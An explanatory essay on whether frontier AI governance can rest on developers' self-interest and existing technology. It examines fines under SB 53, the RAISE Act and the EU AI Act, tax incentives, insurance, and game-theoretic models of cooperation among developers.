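# Can AI governance work through developers' self-interest and existing technology?

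## What these proposals assume

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies face fairly light rules in the United States. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes transparency and safety duties that took effect in California and New York in 2026, and a federal order of June 2026 that lets developers choose whether to show new models to government evaluators. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

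Some designers of AI policy work within two limits. They use only technology that already exists (the existing-technology condition). They also look for self-interested compliance, in which a company follows a rule because breaking it would leave the company worse off, counting penalties, customers, liability and reputation. Enforcers need a reason to act too, since an insurer, auditor or government that has to catch cheats spends money and makes enemies doing so.

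A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, is a small example. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair their software before a wider release. The post proposes making this routine. An agreed group would get each new model two or three months early and publish regular reports on whether it seemed safe. Developers would keep the final say at first. The author argues that most of what the scheme needs already exists, and that developers would have little reason to object to a small delay that doesn't affect their research. They concede that the scheme deals only with everyday harms and would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. One commenter worried that early access would go to organisations that are already powerful and make them more so.

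Several proposals share, in part, the view that AI governance must work within the limits of both self-interest and existing technology. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, comes closest to stating it. Koonin treats the difficulty of checking compliance and the self-interest of the parties as hard constraints, and recommends only policies that fit within them. The argument is mostly about states, which in Koonin's reading of history keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Koonin therefore prefers narrow agreements modeled on the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, where few legitimate customers lose anything. Koonin also wants public funding for interpretability research, which tries to establish what a model has learned and how it will behave, because progress there would loosen the constraints later.

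Other proposals also appeal to self-interest but don't limit themselves to existing technology. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would have few downsides if the feared risks never arrive and would not put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but they also urge the government to speed up the invention of verification tools. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a deal between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Both countries would have a reason to keep the deal, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as giving them time to make systems safe without fear that the other is racing ahead. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready.

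### Why designers accept the limits, and what they give up

These proposals assume that lawmaking is slow compared with AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei later advised companies to set voluntary standards together while legislatures do their work, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

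The law professor Arbel adds a political reason in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). Washington saw AI as a race with China and had little interest in mandates, but senators could support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies. This reason has weakened since Arbel wrote in April 2026. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, and two members of Congress had a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Bills still take time to become law, so the argument from speed has weakened less than the political one.

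Treaties lack political support even where their designers think they would work technically. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge their draft technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. Koonin doubts the technical side as well, because from outside, a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues address the same difficulty by noting that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could locate and monitor. Both arguments are based on present technology, so requiring proposals to use existing technology does not by itself determine which ones qualify.

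No one can guarantee that a new technology will be invented by a given date. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026), which suggests they thought some of those tools were not yet available. People can sometimes stand in for missing equipment. For example, Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and move to tamper-resistant monitors on the chips once engineers have made them.

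Relying on developers' self-interest rules out measures that would prevent great harm but make a developer lose its lead, most obviously slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI leaders who increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that agreeing to slow down together could violate US antitrust law, so even an agreement that suited every developer might need government approval.

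Critics also object to letting companies' interests set the limits of policy. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed how the industry should pace itself. The campaign group Accountable Tech argues in *Zero Trust AI Governance* that policy cannot rely on companies' benevolence, so clear rules should place the burden of proof on them at every stage. Such rules would be harder to get adopted than proposals that appeal to companies' self-interest, which are attractive because companies would accept them more easily. But Accountable Tech's approach may still be right for measures that no company would choose.

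### From accords to treaties

Voluntary accords demand the least. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that leaders of six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, and that President Trump said they would enforce it by "policing each other". Under opt-in certification, a government licenses private bodies to certify developers, and a developer that passes gains some protection from lawsuits. Under insurance, an insurer makes a similar judgment, pays for accidents and can charge careful developers less.

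Rules on the pace of development go further. Amodei's November proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors. Treaties go furthest. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which states would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

The table lists what each design assumes about its parties. A third-party audit is a check by a body that is neither the company nor the government. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares this arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

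| Design | Who complies | Who enforces | Why each would | Tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Developers that sign | Rivals, company boards, auditors | Developers keep public trust and may put off stricter law; auditors earn fees | Internal controls, third-party audits |
| Opt-in certification | Developers that apply | Licensed private certifiers | Developers gain legal protection; certifiers earn fees and want to keep their licences | Agreed tests and audits |
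| Insurance | Developers that buy cover | Insurers | Developers pay lower premiums; insurers pay fewer claims | A way to price the risk |
| Tax and procurement incentives | Developers that want the credit or contract | Tax and purchasing agencies | Developers gain money and customers; governments get safer products without a mandate | A way to tell safety work from other work |
| Rules on pace | Frontier developers in one country | Government, embedded evaluators | No developer loses ground at home if all slow down; government lowers the risk of disaster | Access to training and research records |
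| Treaty | States and their developers | Other member states | Each state's restraint buys its rivals' restraint | Chip tracking, inspectors |

### Tax credits, contracts and prestige

Tax and procurement incentives fit the two limits best. Arbel calls them catalytic regulation, in which governments reward safety instead of punishing its absence and hope that competition will then push companies to be safer. The model is Volvo, which shared the three-point seat belt with its competitors in 1959 and became known for safety, nine years before US federal law required belts in new cars. But Arbel's history also shows that Ford offered belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no competitive edge.

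The main proposal is a tax credit for safety research. Frontier developers are already rich, so the credit is meant to change where they assign their next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Arbel cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave wealthy drug companies a reason to work on rare diseases and preceded hundreds of approvals. AI safety research starts from a low baseline. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by Arbel's account the team got 1% to 2%.

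Safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary development. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. Arbel would use attestation and audits to separate the two, and adds that developers already have every incentive to improve capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. That argument addresses diversion but not relabelling, where a company claims the subsidy for testing it would have done anyway. Relabelling needs no elaborate scheme, and the public would pay for safety work it was already getting.

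A second tax credit would go to businesses that buy certified AI services, and might cover, say, 10% of the bill. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to qualify, much as Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned products to meet US energy-efficiency standards. But Arbel's list of properties to certify includes the interpretability of a model's core reasoning and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only as long as that serves some other aim. Nobody has a dependable test for either property. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year, which keeps the proposal within existing technology but means the credits would at first reward whatever is easy to measure.

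Under the procurement proposal, developers that lead on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Arbel also suggests patents with compulsory licensing at modest rates, because a company that publishes a safety technique bears the cost while its rivals copy it.

Another proposed incentive is prestige. Arbel proposes a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, and argues that prestige is hard to fake. The Baldrige award for quality, which the US government created in 1987, carries no cash prize, yet a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Worksites in a voluntary programme of the US workplace-safety agency earn a flag and have injury rates around half their industries' averages. Neither figure isolates the effect of the honour,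 since well-run companies are the most likely to apply. And if a leaderboard's safety scores track capability, the most capable model could rank first without being the safest.

### Three questions and a remainder

Arbel's incentives face different kinds of problems, and Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* makes the division in its title. Incentives determine whether developers benefit from complying, evidence determines whether others can tell who complies, and standards determine whether anyone knows what a developer must do to be safe.

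Brundage would prefer federal fines as the incentive to comply, but lists other sources of pressure: government and company purchasing rules, investors' checks before large loans, insurers' criteria, and consumers who read safety scorecards. Amodei adds recruitment, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes asking new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then nearly always took an interest in the practice. This is the recollection of someone with a stake in the claim, and the practices that spread this way are probably ones that rivals can copy without falling behind.

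Verification is any way for an outsider to establish whether a party keeps a rule. Brundage names published information, outside assessment, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection works indirectly, because if employees can report violations safely, their silence is some evidence that the rule is being kept.

Questions about incentives and inspection can obscure the question of what developers should do. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a rule could fail to protect anyone even if a developer had good reason to comply, admitted inspectors and followed it faithfully.

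Even if all three answers are yes, governance also depends on organisational will, a company's readiness to carry out a safety measure when doing so means losing money, time or rank. Amodei touches on this in asking whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A measure that benefits the whole company over five years may make one team miss its launch date this month. OpenAI had the computing power it promised its safety team, so it was able to keep that promise. Arbel looks to organisational culture, the habits that govern what people do when no one is watching, but admits that there is no master recipe for it.

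### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company writes and applies to itself. One example is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Self-regulation is usually backed by the threat of law, liability or lost business if it fails. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues in favour of the White House accord that once companies have made public promises, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish them for breaking their word.

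Symbolic compliance means adopting the forms of a rule, such as policies, committees and reports, without the conduct the rule is meant to produce. It can result from a company's own rules or from a statute. Koonin, who favours compulsory record-keeping, warns that it could become "compliance theater". Verification would expose symbolic compliance if it examined conduct. An auditor can confirm that a safety committee exists and meets, but a committee that has never delayed a model may still be there for show.

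Frontier AI offers little evidence on any of this because there are few developers, their promises are recent, and no one has randomly assigned them to strict or lax auditors. Older industries have many more companies and decades of records, including cases of early self-regulation. For example, Arbel recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators set up a body to instil safety norms before regulators had codified them.

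Comparisons with older industries can mislead when regulators have leverage there that they lack over AI developers. Koonin argues that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or release its models openly. Moving a company with large data centres and American customers may be harder than that implies, but AI developers certainly depend less on their regulators than banks do. Older industries also tend to have firmer standards. Food inspectors can test against contaminant limits, and aircraft makers know which tests they must pass. Evidence from those industries is therefore mostly useful for judging whether companies benefit from complying and whether others can check that they comply, and much less useful for deciding what a frontier developer ought to do.

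## When compliance pays for a single company

Economists usually analyse rule-breaking as an ordinary choice, in which people weigh what they would gain against what they might lose. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traced the idea to a day in the 1960s when he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University. He compared the price of a car park with the chance and cost of a ticket, parked illegally on the street, and did not get a ticket.

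In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published 1968), Becker assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, people with the same motives can differ in whether they offend because their costs and benefits differ. Two AI developers that care equally about safety may therefore behave differently if one has more to lose.

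The same reasoning gives a condition for a company. Suppose that a company earns V before counting the cost of a rule. If it complies, it pays a cost C and keeps V − C. If it breaks the rule it saves C, but with probability p an enforcer catches it and imposes a penalty F, and it can expect to lose a further amount L through lawsuits, customers and staff. Its expected earnings are then V − pF − L. Complying is at least as good as cheating when V − C ≥ V − pF − L, which simplifies to:

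C ≤ pF + L

The cost of compliance, C, includes equipment, staff, computing power and delay. Delay can be the largest part. If a new model would raise a company's $50 billion yearly revenue by 10%, each month of delay costs the company about $420 million in revenue.

The probability p is the chance that someone notices the violation and that the enforcer can prove it and decides to act, all of which must happen before a company pays. Because the condition multiplies p by F, an enforcer can in principle make up for rare inspections with heavy fines. But Becker mentions that people with judicial experience think offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

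L is the hardest term to estimate. It counts only the losses that complying would prevent, weighted by their probability, and it depends heavily on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can see that a chatbot invents facts, and a developer that fixes the problem wins business, so L is large whatever regulators do. Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere and have to rely mostly on lawsuits.

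### A $200 million safeguard

Suppose the law requires a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue to install a safeguard costing $200 million, and the company estimates a 10% chance that an enforcer would catch it without one. The expected penalty depends mainly on which law it breaks.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, and the $1 million maximum remains in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026).

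An amendment to New York's RAISE Act also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million, down from $30 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's duties therefore begin a year after California's, not in 2026 as Koonin says.

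Fines in the European Union can be far larger. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum penalty for this company | Expected penalty at 10% | Other losses (L) needed before compliance pays |
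|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | $199.9 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | January 1, 2027 | $1 million | $100,000 | $199.9 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violation | January 1, 2027 | $3 million | $300,000 | $199.7 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) | $150 million | $50 million |

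The fine alone does not make the safeguard worth buying under any of these laws. The EU comes close, since the company would comply if it put the chance of detection above about 13%, or if it expected to lose another $50 million from lawsuits and lower sales. In California even certain detection would not be enough, because the $1 million fine is half a percent of the safeguard's cost. The amendments did not change whether compliance pays, because the original maximums would have produced expected penalties of only $1 million to $3 million.

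California's penalty clause doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one episode. For the fines to match the cost, the court would have to find 2,000 violations, each with the same 10% chance of detection. In Europe, the example probably overstates the fine. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

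But the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, a month's exclusion would cost it about $830 million in sales. Adding a 10% chance of that loss to the expected fine brings the expected total to $233 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, although lost sales overstate lost profit.

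The chance of detection also differs between the laws. SB 53 sets up no inspections, and California relies on published reports, incident reports and employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities. That protection covers only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it before passage. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office, so the state need not fund detection from its general budget. The European Commission can demand documents and order independent evaluations of a model, including access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

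The two American laws also let developers set many of their own obligations. A large developer breaks them by failing to publish the required documents or report incidents, by making misleading statements, or by not following its own safety framework. Neither law lists the safeguards that a framework must contain, so a developer can leave out the $200 million safeguard, or remove it after promising it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A higher fine would make developers more careful to keep their promises but would also give them a reason to promise less.

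Both laws apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and they impose their main duties only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither law would cover a company that reached the same capabilities while staying below the computing threshold.

### Why companies comply when fines are low

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) pointed out that American companies seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected most plants and seldom fined the violators they found. Such low expected fines ought to have produced widespread cheating.

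Harrington's explanation was that regulators watch past offenders more closely. In the model, companies in good standing get few inspections and little or no fine. When the regulator catches a company cheating, it puts that company on a watch list, with frequent inspections and heavier fines. The company can return to good standing only after inspectors have found it complying. A company on the list compares the cost of compliance with this year's expected fine plus the value of getting off the list, so compliance can pay even when it costs more than the expected fine. Companies in good standing may still cheat, so the model predicts a good deal of compliance but not full compliance.

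This method can increase the deterrent effect of a small fine only up to a point. At best, getting off the list saves a company all the fines it would otherwise pay in the future. With a $1 million fine every year, certain detection and a 5% discount rate, those fines are worth about $20 million today, only a tenth of the cost of the safeguard. The method would work much better in Europe. If the Commission tripled the chance of detection to 30% for a company it had already caught, the expected fine would rise to $450 million and the safeguard would be cheaper.

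AI regulators also may not have the problem that Harrington's scheme solves, which is deciding where to send inspectors when there are thousands of factories to oversee. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency with enough expert staff could watch all of them closely from the start.

Another possible explanation for Harrington's puzzle is that L was large because companies feared their customers, neighbours or courts more than the regulator. For frontier developers in the United States, state fines are so small that nearly all the incentive to comply has to come from L.

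### The threat of a stricter law

A company may also accept a voluntary rule to avoid a mandatory one. In Segerson and Miceli's model (*Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, 1998), a regulator offers a company an agreement, and if the company refuses, the legislature may pass a mandatory rule. The company accepts if the agreement costs no more than the mandatory rule would, multiplied by the chance that the rule passes. For instance, if a law requiring the $200 million safeguard has a 30% chance of passing, the company should accept voluntary measures that cost up to $60 million.

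The regulator, likewise, may prefer a modest agreement now to a strict law that will probably never pass, so there is usually a range of terms that both sides would accept. The terms they settle on depend on how likely the law is and who has more bargaining power. If the threat is credible and the regulator can dictate terms, an agreement may achieve as much as the law at lower cost, because the company can choose its own methods. The agreement will require little if the threat is weak or the company can dictate terms. Segerson and Miceli also considered paying part of the company's costs instead of threatening it, which is close to what Arbel's tax credit would do.

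In the basic version of this model, companies obey the mandatory law if it passes. A real developer could instead break the law and risk the penalty, so the threat is only as strong as the cost of the cheaper option. Suppose the future law resembled SB 53, with an expected fine of $100,000. A 30% chance of such a law would justify only $30,000 of voluntary spending, leaving aside lawsuits and lost customers. Legislators who want strong voluntary agreements need to threaten a law with strong penalties.

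Support for binding rules grew during 2026, so under the model, developers should now be willing to offer more than they would have in the spring. But signing an accord can make a law seem less necessary. A developer might sign for that reason alone, and would have little reason to keep its commitments once the threat of legislation had passed.

### Harm too large to pay for

For the largest harms, a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident causing $1 trillion in damage. It prevents $1 billion in expected damage a year, so society should want it. But a company with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, less than the safeguard costs. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for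 all the harm it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of the effect, and work by Boomhower that found compulsory insurance helped in oil and gas drilling. In theory, having few assets could also make a company more careful, because victims could otherwise win in court the money it spends on safety. This second effect is small when accidents are very unlikely, which is the case that matters here.

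Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay it. Many start-ups probably could not, because much of their value lies in algorithms and staff, which creditors can't easily turn into cash. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have been able to raise the money if investors stayed confident. These assessments use figures from the first half of 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. It has since prepared to go public.

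Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main problem in this industry. The conclusion depends on the choice of $20 billion, a measure of what insurers can pay, not of how much harm AI could do. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers could pay for a disaster near that threshold, but a trillion-dollar disaster would ruin most of them.

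Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls this charity hazard, and argues that it is growing as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. Besides bailing a company out, the government might pay for the emergency response, help the victims, or offer the company loans and contracts afterwards. Such help seems to have been quite limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010. A major AI accident might also turn the public against the industry, which would lead to new restrictions on developers and make a rescue less likely.

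Even a company that would have to pay in full may misjudge the odds of an accident, and the condition depends on its managers' own estimate of the risk. If they put the chance of the trillion-dollar accident at 1 in 100,000 when it is 1 in 1,000, they will estimate the company's expected loss at $500,000 instead of $50 million. Trout gives several reasons to expect errors in this direction. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, venture capitalists reward big gambles, and there has not yet been a major AI accident that would lead people to correct their estimates. There is also a version of the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, and similarly, the company that builds the most powerful AI agents fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

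Trout also guesses that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. This is only a hunch about two people, but if it is right, making developers able to pay would not be enough to make them careful, since they are also competing for the market.

### Insurance as a repair

Insurance could help by turning a remote loss into an annual premium. Trout makes the most detailed case for using insurance to regulate frontier AI, but works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products. The company did not fund the research.

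The argument starts from an ideal world in which liability works perfectly and companies take exactly as much care as is worth its cost. Real companies depart from that level because of distortions such as being unable to pay full damages (judgment-proofness), expecting a rescue, and overconfidence. Insurance adds moral hazard, because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their clients, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover the worst, and funding safety research. Trout calls this their regulatory effect. Insurance reduces harm overall only when this effect outweighs the moral hazard, which can happen only where there were distortions to correct.

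Car insurance offers some encouraging examples. American insurers jointly fund a research institute and developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

Trout sees the most room for improvement in preventing large frontier AI accidents that harm outsiders. Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent these. Prevention research is expensive at the outset, and rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company could also damage the others' reputations, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Most existing insurance would not help, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. There is less to fix for everyday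 faults, and start-ups and established insurers already sell some cover for them.

Lower premiums alone would probably not cover the cost of an expensive safeguard. If the yearly chance of a $20 billion claim is 1 in 1,000, a fair premium is $20 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk entirely would save the developer $20 million a year, a tenth of its cost. The saving would match the cost only if the chance of such a claim were 1 in 100. Insurers charge extra for risks they are unsure about, which would narrow the gap, but an insurer that wanted the safeguard installed would most likely have to require it as a condition of cover.

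Developers are unlikely to buy this insurance unless they have to. Overconfident companies think they don't need it, and companies that could never pay for a disaster gain little by insuring against one. Trout therefore recommends a legal mandate limited to catastrophic accidents. It would encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders, like the one American nuclear operators have. The mandate would also forbid pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because a developer with a captive would still be judging its own risk.

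Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents and can vote on its board, so each has a reason to make sure the others are careful. A single insurer would also keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. But a pool of five or six developers is so small that one huge claim could overwhelm it. The members might also agree on lenient standards that suited them all. And the scheme relies on self-interest only once it is running. Starting it requires legislation, which many proposals of this kind are designed to avoid.

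No insurer could pay for human extinction. Trout responds that if smaller catastrophes have similar causes to the worst ones, measures that prevent the smaller ones should also reduce the risk of the worst.

### Lessons from cyber insurance

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, doubt that insurers often make their clients safer. Sceptics point to insurers that failed to control moral hazard or set prices too low to win customers. Some insurers helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

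A liability insurer pays when a client loses a claim, so it can save money by making accidents rarer or by making fault harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply this to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, using the history of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about clients' security, which lowered the clients' liability but increased the risk of further harm. A study by Talesh found that employment insurers similarly coached employers mostly on avoiding lawsuits and did less to improve the workplace. An insurer that behaved this way would encourage symbolic compliance among AI developers.

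Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and proposes stricter liability as the remedy. If victims did not have to prove that a developer was careless, insurers would gain much less from hiding evidence of carelessness. Very large policies should also make insurers act early, because they cannot afford to learn from the claims after a few disasters.

Both points are reasonable, but they make the proposal depend on a change in liability law as well as an insurance mandate. The record of cyber insurance is also discouraging. Cyber insurers had real claims to learn from, yet Talesh and Cunningham, whose study Trout cites, found that new data and technology had changed their behaviour very little. An insurer of frontier AI would begin with no catastrophic claims. Trout's case studies of cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism suggest that insurers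 can price dangers they know to be uncertain, but struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of. They could sensibly insist on familiar precautions, such as protecting a model from theft. But for a risk such as losing control of a model, they would have little basis for choosing the conditions of cover beyond what developers could tell them.

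## When rivals and enforcers must also cooperate

The condition C ≤ pF + L leaves out what a company's rivals do. Delaying a month for a safeguard hurts a developer much more if a competitor skips that safeguard, since the competitor may win customers and staff who don't come back. A rule can therefore leave all developers better off if everyone follows it, even though each would do better still by breaking it while the others comply.

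The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this situation. Suppose two developers each choose every month whether to comply with a safety rule or cheat. The table shows what one developer earns, in made-up units. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cheats | 4 | 1 |

Cheating earns 1 more than complying whatever the rival does, so both developers cheat and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by complying. A developer that cheats while its rival complies earns 4 by free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without practising it. A developer that holds back alone earns 0, and that risk may help explain why Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

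### Why slow detection undoes cooperation

Developers that expect to keep competing can each comply for as long as the other seems to, and threaten to stop for good if they find out that the other has cheated. Whether this threat works depends on how much they value the future and how quickly they notice cheating.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. If both developers always comply, each earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Now suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for k months. The cheat earns 4 in each of those months and 1 in every month afterwards, which adds up to (4(1 − δ^k) + δ^k)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^k, which simplifies to:

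δ^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

If the rival notices a violation within a month (k = 1), the discount factor has to be at least 0.33, so even quite impatient developers would comply. If noticing takes three months, it has to be at least 0.69, and if it takes twelve, at least 0.91. If nobody ever found out, no amount of patience would be enough. The speed of verification therefore helps determine whether complying is in a developer's interest. When AI company employees asked in July 2026 for tools to slow development, they were partly asking for faster verification.

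Cooperation is harder to sustain in a race that someone can win for good, because the discount factor must also reflect the chance that the race ends before next month. Suppose a developer values next month's payoff at 99% of this month's, but sees a 10% chance each month that the race will end. Its effective discount factor is about 0.89, and cooperation lasts only if detection takes nine months or less. If both developers know which month will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate at any point. Neither has a reason to comply in the last month, so the threat of cheating then can't deter cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

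The threshold also depends on the payoff for cheating alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 7/9, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.78 with k = 1 and 0.92 with k = 3.

Constant checking takes a lot of resources, so partners who trust each other may check less often. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes strategies that check a partner closely at first and then only occasionally. When checking takes a lot of resources, these strategies do better than checking every time, but they also slow detection. In the example above, a one-in-three chance of checking each month raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to 0.60.

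Carrying out this threat also puts everyone else at risk, because a developer punishes its rival by abandoning its own safety precautions. If detection sometimes produces false alarms, permanent retaliation could end a sound agreement by mistake.

### Penalties, fear and trust

A government can change the developers' payoffs by fining those that cheat. In the example, an expected fine of more than 1 makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does, so the developers no longer need to threaten each other.

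Fear of a shared disaster can also change developers' incentives. Suppose that if either developer cheats, both face a risk of disaster with an expected loss of 2 each, and that the risk is the same if both cheat. A developer that cheats alone now gets 2, one that complies alone gets −2, and if both cheat, each gets −1. A developer does best to comply if its rival complies (3 against 2) and to cheat if its rival cheats (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. In this example, a developer should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply.

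The result depends on how much risk the second developer adds by cheating. If it added as much as the first, both would get −3 when both cheated, and each would do better to comply whatever the other did. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a developer less if it believes that someone else will cause one anyway.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) turns this kind of reasoning into five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. Each factor corresponds to a number in the game. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time.

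| Factor | Change in the game | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher chance that the rival complies | Openness about safety work |
| Shared upside | Higher payoff when both comply (3) | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Smaller loss from complying alone (0) | Customers who stay with a careful company |
| Low advantage | Lower payoff from cheating alone (4) | Fines and liability |
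| Shared downside | Lower payoff when both cheat (1) | Accidents that hurt the whole industry |

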